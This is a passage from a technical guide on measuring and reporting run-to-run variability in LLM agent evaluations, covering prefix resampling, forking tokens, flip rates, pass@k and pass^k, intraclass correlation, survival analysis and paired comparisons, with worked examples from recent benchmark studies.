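Finding a change that rescues a failed run is a weaker test of where the run went wrong. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and reruns everything after it to find replacements that lead to success. This is useful for repair, but giving an agent the right answer at a late step could rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

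### When the last turn decides

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) resampled only the last turn of simulated medical consultations, in which an LLM doctor questions an LLM patient, orders tests and then gives a diagnosis. For each of four models, they took 200 runs (ten for each of 20 scenarios), kept everything before the diagnosis fixed, and had the model generate the diagnosis ten times per run. This produced 2,000 diagnoses per model.

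| Model | Consistent: all ten correct or all ten wrong | Ambiguous: three to seven correct | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% | 2% |

Gill and colleagues conclude that the consultation mostly, but not entirely, determines the outcome. For GPT-5-mini, "mostly" overstates this, because only 40% of its runs were fully consistent. Ten repeats also can't prove that a result is fixed, because a diagnosis that is correct 95% of the time would be correct in all ten repeats in 60% of tests.

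With GPT-5.6-Terra, the outcome was nearly always settled before the final turn, so an engineer would need to search the earlier questions and tests. With GPT-5-mini, the final turn was close to a coin flip in about a third of runs, and searching the earlier turns would not explain those results.

The study covered only scenarios where a model's runs had mixed outcomes. Cases that a model always gets right or always gets wrong would probably be more consistent, so these shares don't describe a typical consultation.

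*Divergent Paths* also suggests a low-compute way to choose where to start resampling. Gill and colleagues trained a small model to predict a run's outcome from the actions and responses so far, using a few finished runs of the same task as examples. On a customer-service benchmark, it made a confident prediction partway through 45% of runs, and 84% of those predictions were correct. An engineer could look first at the turns where the prediction changes sharply. The predictor finds only correlations, so the engineer would still need to resample from those turns to check whether they affect the outcome.

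### The same search, token by token

An earlier version of this method works on single tokens. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced it as Forking Paths Analysis and tested it on GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. They began with one finished answer and went through its tokens in order. At each position, they generated 30 continuations from every token that had a probability of at least 5%. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$, the distribution at position $t$ is

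$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before that position. A sudden change in $o_t$ marks a *forking token*. In one answer about an actress, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely result until token 34. There the model began to write "Mia Sara", and almost all later continuations ended with that wrong name.

A statistical test found at least one sudden change in 43% of the answers to general-knowledge exam questions, 27% of those to school maths problems, and none of those to a simple coin-flip puzzle. Some of these changes occurred at tokens as minor as an opening parenthesis. The percentages are rough because each task had only 30 questions. The analysis took about a million tokens per answer.

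The follow-up, *Forking Fast* by Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), separated real forks from sampling noise. It used two models, also small and dated, with 8 billion parameters each. With up to 1,000 continuations per alternative token, most small jumps disappeared, leaving smooth stretches and a few sharp changes. The noise shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, as the standard-error formula predicts.

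Pooling results from neighbouring positions between suspected forks can reduce the number of samples needed. In a test that checked every fourth token, pooling made five continuations per alternative about as informative as 25. But around the largest forks, it was slightly worse than the raw counts, so it offers little help in measuring a decisive label. Checking only every sixteenth token more than doubled the error around forks.

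Choosing the points better also saves continuations. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) interrupts a model's reasoning at line breaks, asks for the final answer immediately and measures how far the answer has shifted since the last interruption. In one maths problem, ten points chosen this way captured 3.6 times as much movement in $V$ as ten chosen by the model's uncertainty about its next token. The method's average advantage over an LLM judge that read the reasoning was small. On a set of science questions, its error in reconstructing the curve was 5.94 to 5.99, compared with 6.04 for the judge.

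The provider's engineer could adapt this by asking the planner after each turn which track it would choose now. The question and its answer should stay out of the conversation so they can't influence the rest of the run.

### Gradual drift

Sometimes no single turn is decisive. In 30 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues studied, the largest drop in the chance of success made up less than half of the total loss. In one of these runs, 6 of 8 continuations from step 5 succeeded, but the chance of success then gradually disappeared over some twenty steps while the agent pursued a mistaken idea.

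Macar and colleagues found similar drift within a model's reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, then copied longer and longer parts of the resulting reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence.

In such cases, an engineer can report a stretch of turns or the point of no return, but not a single cause. The curve can still show when to restart. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent 240 times at points where a fresh attempt seemed better than continuing, and 39% of the restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. The 26% estimate may be somewhat low, because they picked points where $V$ looked low.

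### Systems that can't go back

Prefix resampling requires a system that can return to an earlier state. The internet provider can restore a transcript, but it can't take back an email or safely issue the same refund ten times. The test therefore needs a copy of the billing system and a simulated customer. $V(t)$ then describes the system together with that simulated customer. Shah's method also excludes tools with real side effects. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build practice environments that can return to a saved state, then compare alternative decisions from that state.

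Even a test environment may be impossible to restore exactly. Shen and colleagues tried to rebuild each state by repeating the agent's recorded commands, which worked for 70 of 94 runs. They excluded the other 24 because those runs printed values that changed every time, such as random identifiers.

A saved state can also look complete when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the software's current position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference.

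Estimating $V(t)$ doesn't require an exact repeat, because the continuations should use new random draws. Sharing random numbers between copies is a greater risk, because ten continuations that all meet the same tool failures are not ten independent samples.

### Two turns that matter only together

Suppose a conversation fails only if the classifier chooses the wrong label on both turn two and turn four, with an independent probability of 0.3 each time. $V$ starts at 0.91, falls to 0.70 after the first wrong label and then to 0 after the second. Most of the drop happens at turn four, so that error looks mostly responsible, although both were necessary. With substitution, correcting either label prevents the failure, so each error looks fully responsible.

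Shah divides the responsibility with the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. The failure probability is 0.09 when the system redraws both labels, 0.30 when the engineer keeps one wrong label in place, and 1 when both stay wrong. Each label's share is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455$$

The two shares add up to 0.91, the difference between certain failure and the usual failure rate of 0.09. In a simulation with this structure, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. Shah tested the method against known answers only in artificial examples like this, so its accuracy on real conversations is unknown.

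Twenty turns have more than a million combinations of right and wrong labels, so Shah's software samples the orders at random. An engineer who already suspects two labels can test all four combinations directly. Reading some of the resulting conversations is worthwhile because a label kept from the original run may make no sense once an earlier turn has changed.

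## How to measure the instability of a case and of a test suite

The simplest measure of a case's instability is its *flip rate*, the probability that two independent runs of the case end in different outcomes. A test suite, a set of cases run together, takes more than one number to describe, because an average success rate of 60% could come from cases that each succeed 60% of the time or from a mix of cases that always succeed and cases that always fail.

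### The flip rate of one case

If a run succeeds with probability $p$, two runs differ when the first succeeds and the second fails, or the other way round:

$$F = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The flip rate is zero when the outcome never changes, and it reaches its maximum of 50% when success and failure are equally likely. The internet provider's "complaint" or "question" case has a success rate of 61%, so its flip rate is 48%.

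In practice, the engineer has to estimate $F$ from a limited number of runs. Suppose $c$ of $m$ runs succeed. Putting $c/m$ into the formula gives a result that is slightly too low on average, because it amounts to comparing every run with itself as well as with the others. The unbiased estimate counts only pairs of different runs:

$$\hat F = \frac{c(m-c)}{m(m-1)/2}$$

With twelve successes in twenty runs, 96 of the 190 pairs disagree, which gives 51% instead of 48%. An estimate can exceed 50% even though the true flip rate can't. These twenty runs are compatible with any success rate from about 39% to 78%, so the true flip rate could be from about 34% to 50%. The flip rate also includes any changes caused by the grader.

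When a case has more than two possible outcomes, the flip rate is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$. Larsen's request for copyrighted material, with 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, has an estimated flip rate of 59%. If the 7 full answers had been refusals instead, Larsen's index would still be 0.55, but the flip rate would fall to 52%.

Another common measure is *entropy*, which comes from information theory:

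$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 bits for a case that always ends the same way and 1 bit for an even split between two outcomes. It gives more weight to rare outcomes than the flip rate does. A case that fails 5% of the time has 29% of the maximum entropy for two outcomes, but only 19% of the maximum flip rate. But entropy has no unbiased estimate. For a case with an even split, estimates from five runs average 0.83 bits instead of 1, so comparing entropies from different numbers of runs can be misleading. The flip rate is also easier to interpret.

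### Rare outcomes

An outcome with probability $q$ fails to appear in $m$ runs with probability $(1-q)^m$. Small numbers of runs therefore often miss a rare outcome altogether:

| True rate of the outcome | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
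| 1% | 95% | 82% | 299 |

Five successes in five runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and twenty successes in twenty runs with a rate of up to 14%.

Seeing an outcome once takes fewer runs than measuring how often it occurs. If 3 of 29 runs fail, the true failure rate could be from about 4% to 26%. An engineer who suspects that a rare label causes the failures can save runs by setting that label by hand.

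### Graded scores with two peaks

When the outcome is a score instead of a success or failure, the engineer can look for two peaks in the distribution of scores. The *dip test* measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the closest one that has a single peak. The engineer can also check whether a mixture of two bell curves fits the scores much better than one bell curve does.

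Both methods are weak with few runs. If one peak contains 10% of the runs, a set of ten will include on average one run from that peak, which will look like an outlier. Two groups can also form a single peak. If the groups are equally large and follow bell curves of the same width, they merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report some scores that varied widely between runs of the same task, though they ran each task only three times. Their agents did office work in real business software through a browser and earned points for each correct result. On a task about an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679. On an expense claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times.

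Shi and colleagues attribute the differences to "bifurcation" points, where small differences in sampling send an agent down a different path and too few steps remain to recover. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by resampling from those points. The scores also don't establish that there are two peaks. Qwen's three scores seem to form a pair and an outlier, but three draws from a flat distribution would be at least this lopsided 29% of the time. They would be at least as lopsided as Sonnet's three scores 63% of the time.

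A gap between scores can also come from one small error. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 lost only one of 33 points directly for a wrong customer record, but it lost nine more on four later checks that depended on that record.

Scores on the two tasks also vary unusually widely. Across four models, the best of three runs scored on average about 8 points out of 100 higher than a single run. If scores on a task roughly follow a bell curve, this implies a typical standard deviation of 9 or 10 points. Sonnet's three scores have a standard deviation of 35.

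Under the benchmark's stricter measure, a run succeeds only if it passes every check. All the runs described here failed it, so their flip rate would be zero even though Qwen's scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.80.

Dividing a graded outcome into stages is often more practical than searching for peaks. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* for a coding agent that had to find and operate specialized scientific models. They recorded whether each run finished, then whether its score beat a trivial answer by a set margin, and finally how close it came to the specialized model's published performance. Among finished runs, 54% failed to beat the trivial answer when the agent estimated the distances of galaxies, compared with 0.5% when it classified DNA sequences. An average score would have mixed these failures with differences in quality among the successful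 runs.

### Two suites with the same average

For a suite, two measures describe what happens over several attempts. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed, both averaged over the $N$ cases:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k$$

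Here $p_i$ is the success rate of case $i$. Two suites can have the same average and very different values for these measures:

| | Every case succeeds 60% of the time | 60% of cases always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| pass^5 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Average flip rate | 0.48 | 0 |

If the system can recognize failure, retrying a failed run would usually help in the first suite. It would never help in the second, where the engineer has to fix the cases that always fail.

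Real suites lie between these extremes. Wiedmann and colleagues tried 432 configurations of their agent on each task and ran each one five times. The table shows how many configurations always finished, sometimes finished or never finished, next to what chance would produce if every configuration had the same probability of finishing:

| Task | Runs that finished | Always / sometimes / never | Expected with equal probabilities |
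|---|---|---|---|
| Distances of galaxies | 76% | 55% / 40% / 5% | 26% / 74% / 0% |
| Folding of RNA | 62% | 21% / 72% / 7% | 9% / 90% / 1% |

On the RNA task, most configurations could go either way. On the galaxy task, the configuration settled the result more often.

Estimating pass^k takes some care. If $c$ of $m$ runs succeed, the unbiased estimate for a case is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded:

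$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

For twelve successes in twenty runs and $k=5$, this gives 792/15,504, or 0.05. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 0.08. This simpler method overestimates on average. With only five runs of a case whose true success rate is 0.6, its average result is 0.19, more than twice the true value of 0.08.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) applied the simpler method to twelve voice agents that handle calls about flights, staff matters and IT problems. Most of these systems chain a speech recognizer, a language model and a speech generator. Simulated callers went through each of 213 scenarios five times. The median difference between pass@5 and pass^5 on accuracy was 0.44, and the true difference is probably larger because the reported pass^5 values are likely too high.

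The system with the highest average accuracy, a chain built around GPT-5.4, was less reliable than GPT-Realtime-1.5. The chain succeeded in 50% of runs and had a pass^5 of 0.22, while GPT-Realtime-1.5 succeeded in 47% and had a pass^5 of 0.28. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order could be due to chance.

### What the intraclass correlation adds

The intraclass correlation (ICC), which Krzemińska and colleagues used to measure the repeatability of classifiers, can also describe a suite, with cases in place of segments of calls:

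$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the cases' success rates, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between runs of the same case. The ICC is 0 for the first suite in the comparison above and 1 for the second.

For yes/no outcomes, the two variances add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average success rate, and the average flip rate $\bar F$ is $2\sigma_w^2$. Therefore

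$$\bar F = 2\mu(1-\mu)(1-\text{ICC})$$

The ICC doesn't determine the flip rate on its own, which matters for interpreting Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran each question of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, 64 times with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The last column applies the formula to their results:

| Difficulty level | Model | Success rate | ICC | Implied average flip rate |
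|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 15% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 18% |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o, as well as more capable, because its ICC is higher at every level. But on the hardest questions, two runs of GPT-5 disagree about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o. GPT-4o nearly always fails those questions, so its outcomes are predictable, but its ICC is low because its success rates differ little from one question to another. Mustahsan and colleagues also advise engineers to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. An engineer who followed this advice could replace a component with one whose outcomes flip more often between runs.

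Their estimates also fall as the number of runs rises. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, the ICC is 0.648 with two runs per question and 0.561 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean, and recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Most of the decline comes from their formula, which counts all the variance in observed success rates as real differences between questions. With $T$ runs per question, that variance is $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/T$, and the second term is due to chance. Based on the 64-run results, this error alone would give a two-run ICC of 0.64 on the easiest level and 0.71 on the middle one, where they found 0.706. On the hardest level, it would give a steeper decline than they observed.

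Subtracting the extra term removes the problem. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, did this for 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. Using two or three runs on half of the problems, they predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08.

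ICC varies widely between systems. Zhou and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.95, and about 80% of their problems had the same outcome in all five runs. In the voice-agent study, differences between scenarios accounted for at most 47% of the variance in measures that needed no LLM grader, and in some cases for none of it. The provider's system resembles these voice agents more closely than it resembles a model that writes one short program. Bogavelli and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the agents, but some of it may come from the simulated caller, which is also a language model.

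Anyone who quotes an ICC should state what forms the groups. *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which LLM agents compete in a simulated marketplace, reports an ICC of 0.626, but it groups the runs by model and not by case. This value therefore measures how well one run distinguishes between models. The benchmark also gives the standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ runs:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}}{1+(k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

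The formula also applies to cases. To rank cases by difficulty with a reliability of 0.9, an engineer needs four runs per case if the ICC is 0.74 and 21 if it is 0.30.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software repairs. It paired each model with two *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model search files and run commands. It ran each pair on the whole suite ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 runs.

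In each of the twelve set-ups, the best and worst of the ten suite scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With Qwen3-32B and one of the scaffolds, for example, scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Anyone who ran the suite once could easily mistake a difference of two or three points for progress.

The variation persisted at temperature zero. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six combinations and lower in none, although ten runs are too few to show that the increases are real. Temperature zero also lowered the average score of DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% with the other.

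A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks means that two rounds of the suite disagree on about $2(500 \times 0.015)^2 \approx 112$ tasks, a flip rate of 22%, by the calculation used for the phone-app benchmark. This figure is rough because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is imprecise.

The measures for repeated attempts tell the same story. The last column shows pass@5 and pass^5 for an imaginary suite in which every task has the agent's average success rate:

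| Agent | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@5 and pass^5 if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 88% and 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 99% and 10% |

Both agents are far from a suite of identical coin flips, but both also have many tasks that they solve only sometimes.

In the paper's introduction, 24.9 points is the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but in the results section it is the largest increase from pass@1 (the average) to pass@5 (the best case), for Devstral-2 at temperature zero. The results section must be right, because DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 (the worst case) are 37.4 points apart.

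Runs of the same task diverged within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature zero. In the example from the earlier section, two runs of Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the Django web framework. Where their texts diverged, one run wrote that it would "search for" the class, then looked in a single file. The other wrote that it would "check" the source code, then searched a whole directory. The first run eventually put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file, while the second solved the task.

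The paper presents this as a small difference that grew into opposite outcomes. The wording may have mattered, but a single pair of runs can't prove it, since two runs that both began with "search for" might also have ended differently. Resampling many continuations from each version would show whether the wording changed how often each outcome occurs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The same study calculates how many times an engineer must run each of two systems to detect a difference between their suite scores. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a score and $\Delta$ is the true difference, then for a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detection,

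$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The table gives the results for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in the experiment:

| True improvement | $\sigma$ = 0.7 points | $\sigma$ = 1.5 points | $\sigma$ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each run covers the entire suite. The entries of 1 are sufficient only if the engineer already knows $\sigma$ from earlier experiments, since $\sigma$ can't be estimated from a single score.

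Smaller suites need more repetition. With 100 similar tasks instead of 500, $\sigma$ would rise from 1.5 to about 3.4 points, and detecting a 2-point improvement would take 45 runs instead of 9, for the same total of 4,500 task attempts per system. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, found that small reasoning models needed about 32 attempts per question before their scores on two short maths contests and a science test generally came within a point of their 64-attempt scores. Even with 64 attempts, exact repeats of the experiment differed by up to 1.4 points.

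The formula assumes that suite scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The experimenters tested this in each of the twelve set-ups and found no significant departure in eleven, although the test has little power with ten scores. Normally distributed suite scores don't rule out split results in individual cases, because the sum of many independent yes/no results is approximately normal even if each one is a coin flip between two opposite outcomes. Two peaks in the suite scores would suggest that many cases fail together, perhaps because a shared service is sometimes down.

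More runs can't remove all the uncertainty if the engineer wants to know how the system would do on new cases. With $N$ cases and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)$$

Repeating runs shrinks only the second term, so it can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1/ICC, however many runs there are. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, this factor was 1.34, which would make a confidence interval only 14% narrower. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when $\sigma_b^2$ is five times $\sigma_w^2$, running 100 cases four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running ten cases forty times each.

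If the engineer cares only about the cases in the suite, for example when checking whether a new prompt has broken any of them, the first term disappears and every extra run helps. Treating all the runs as independent gives the wrong interval for both purposes. In Zhou and colleagues' data, that interval was about half the correct width for new cases and about twice the correct width for the fixed suite. A third purpose, finding out which cases flip, requires many runs of each case, however many cases there are.

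### The turn at which runs commit

A flip rate describes how runs end but not when they separate. *Survival analysis*, a method from medical research for studying how long patients live, can show that time from ordinary logs. The engineer first chooses an event that marks commitment, such as the first action that belongs to only one track. For the provider, this could be starting a refund or a line test.

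The *hazard* $h(t)$ is the probability that a run commits on turn $t$ if it hasn't done so before. The *survival function* $S(t)$ is the probability that it is still uncommitted after turn $t$:

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\big(1-h(u)\big)$$

Suppose the engineer has twenty runs of one case:

| Turn | Uncommitted runs at the start | Runs that commit | Hazard | Still uncommitted afterwards, $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
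| 1 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Six runs were uncommitted after turn two, but one simulated customer then left, so only five began turn three. Statisticians call the run that ended early *censored*. The calculation, known as the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, includes a censored run for the turns it lasted, which avoids discarding the run or guessing how it would have continued. The method assumes that leaving is unrelated to committing, which would be false if customers left because they expected a long round of troubleshooting.

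In this example, 70% of runs commit within two turns, so those turns are a good place to start prefix resampling. Counting refunds and line tests separately would show whether one track takes longer to establish than the other.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied the method to 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, one of eight small or older models chose between a small reward, which ended the run, and waiting for a larger one. The models took the small reward in about 17% of runs, including around 6% in which they took it at the very start. The average hazard over the remaining steps was below 1%. The overall rate alone would not have shown this early peak.

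The pooled hazard can fall even if no individual run becomes safer as it continues. Suppose half of the cases have a constant hazard of 50% per turn and the other half 5%. The pooled hazard falls from 28% on the first turn to 21% on the second and 15% on the third, because the high-hazard cases tend to drop out first. Bogdanov and colleagues combined models and instructions that differed in this way, including some instructions that told the agent to act as a child who craved the treat. Repeating a single case avoids this mixing, but differences in early labels between runs can have the same effect, so it is worth drawing a separate curve for each label.

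The choice of event also matters. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) started from questions that nine models had answered correctly, then had a simulated user challenge each answer for up to eight turns. The event was the model's first wrong answer. This measures how soon a model gives way, but the model may return to the right answer on the next turn, so a first wrong answer doesn't show that it has committed to being wrong. For the provider, a first "fault" label has the same weakness, and an action that the system can't take back is a better event to measure.

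Li and colleagues found that a sudden change of subject between two user messages raised the hazard, while a large total amount of change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. They suggest that models adapt. But conversations that survive longer also have more time to accumulate changes, which may explain at least part of the second result. Engineers looking for warning signs in the logs should therefore compare runs at the same turn, using only data up to that turn.

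## How to report results that change from run to run

A success rate of 61% could describe one case that succeeds in some runs and fails in others, a suite in which 61% of the cases always succeed and the rest always fail, or a stable system with an inconsistent grader. To tell these apart, a reader needs the counts behind the percentage, the labels, and the conditions of the runs.

The internet provider's engineer could report the "complaint" or "question" case like this. The numbers are invented and follow the earlier example, including the 30 conversations that reached the turn limit.

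| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | One opening message, with a second model playing the customer |
| Runs | 100, on 1 and 2 December 2026, none left out |
| Outcomes | 61 solved, 9 unsolved, 30 unfinished |
| Success rate | 61% of all runs (95% interval 51% to 70%), 87% of finished runs |
| Flip rate | 48%, counting unfinished runs as failures |
| Turn classifier's labels | "complaint" 60, "question" 40 |
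| Planner's first action | Account check 60, help article 40 |
| Outcomes after "complaint" | 57 solved, 3 unsolved, 0 unfinished |
| Outcomes after "question" | 4 solved, 6 unsolved, 30 unfinished (all at the turn limit) |
| Label set by hand, 20 runs each | 19 solved with "complaint", 2 with "question" |
| Grader | Graded each finished run three times and gave 67 of the 70 the same grade each time; a person read 30 transcripts and disagreed with 2 grades |
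| Harmful outcomes | No wrong charge or refund in 100 runs, so the rate could still be as high as 3% |
| Settings | Exact model and prompt version for every node, temperature 1, no fixed seed, hosted service with unknown batching and caching |
| Claim | Branching at the turn classifier; no test of strict bistability |

Engineers are most likely to leave out the rows that split outcomes by label, but the success rate and flip rate can't replace those rows. For a whole suite, a data file with one line per run can hold the same information.

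The settings matter because a model's name doesn't fully identify what ran. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because they compress its weights. The guide recommends that evaluators record the provider, the model version, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, and the inference and scoring settings, and that they keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader.

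### Comparing two versions

Suppose the engineer rewrites the classifier's prompt, then runs 50 cases ten times with each version. The 500 runs of one version are not 500 independent pieces of evidence about new cases, because every ten share a case. The simplest remedy is to treat the ten runs as a group, calculate one success rate per case and version, and subtract. If $\hat p_i$ is the observed success rate of case $i$ and $N$ is the number of cases, then

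$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat p_i^{\,\text{new}} - \hat p_i^{\,\text{old}}\big), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average improvement, SE is its standard error and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the 50 differences. If the average improvement is 4 points and $s_d$ is 15 points, the standard error is 2.1 points and the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 8 points.

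Pairing the cases keeps differences in their difficulty out of the comparison. If the cases' success rates have a standard deviation of 35 points under each version, comparing the two averages without pairing would give a standard error of 7 points, more than three times the standard error with pairing.

This interval is for new cases of the same kind, not for these 50 cases alone. In its publication AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST likewise distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population they come from. According to NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the publication in February 2026, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Anyone reporting a comparison should therefore state which of the two it estimates.

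The average can also hide a case that has become much worse, so the engineer should list the cases that changed most. But even if nothing has changed, testing 50 cases at the 5% level will flag two or three of them on average. Rerunning the flagged cases can show which changes are real.

Choosing test cases by their past failures creates a subtler error, because it can make a useless prompt look like an improvement. Suppose each case succeeds half the time. An engineer runs each one five times with the old prompt, picks those with at most one success, and tests the new prompt only on them. The chosen cases will have succeeded in about 17% of their old runs. If the new prompt has no effect, they will still succeed about 50% of the time when tested again. Rerunning the old prompt on the chosen cases avoids this mistake, as does tuning the prompt on one set of cases and reporting results on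 another.

### The no-change control

Rerunning an unchanged system is useful in every comparison because it shows how much results differ by chance alone. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of "complaint" labels in one case from 60% to 80%. An engineer who pairs old runs with new ones will find different labels in 44% of the pairs. Two runs of the old version already differ 48% of the time, so the 44% doesn't show that the prompt had an effect.

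Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, build this control into a test that compares an agent's paths on original and altered inputs. The same calculation works for two versions of a system. It adds the average similarity within each group of runs and subtracts twice the average similarity across the groups. If similarity is 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise, the result here is

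$$0.52 + 0.68 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08$$

With two identical versions, the expected result is zero, however unstable they are.

A pipeline for diagnosing rare diseases provides a real no-change control, although the experiment looks like a test of the pipeline's parts. Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, used a language model to rerank a list of 10 or 30 candidate diseases for each patient. Three more agents then checked the top diagnosis, suggested a follow-up finding and wrote a summary. They ran after the ranking and couldn't change it. Chen removed each one in turn, reran the pipeline on 624 patients, and measured how often the correct disease came first:

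| Agent removed | Change in accuracy with 10 candidates | Change in accuracy with 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the top diagnosis | −1.28 points | −1.76 points |
| Writes the summary | +2.40 points | +0.80 points |
| Suggests a follow-up finding | +0.80 points | +0.16 points |

Each rerun called the ranking model again at temperature 0.3, and its new scores changed some of the rankings. Someone who didn't know the design might conclude instead that writing a summary harms the diagnosis. None of the six differences was statistically significant. The largest had a p-value of 0.063, and if the six comparisons were independent, at least one would be that extreme by chance about a third of the time.

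The overall scores also don't show how many individual results changed. The score dropped by 1.76 points, a net loss of 11 patients, but the result changed for 57 patients, 34 for the worse and 23 for the better, a flip rate of about 9%. With 57 changes in random directions, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{57}/624$, or 1.2 points, so gaps of up to about 2.4 points are not unusual.

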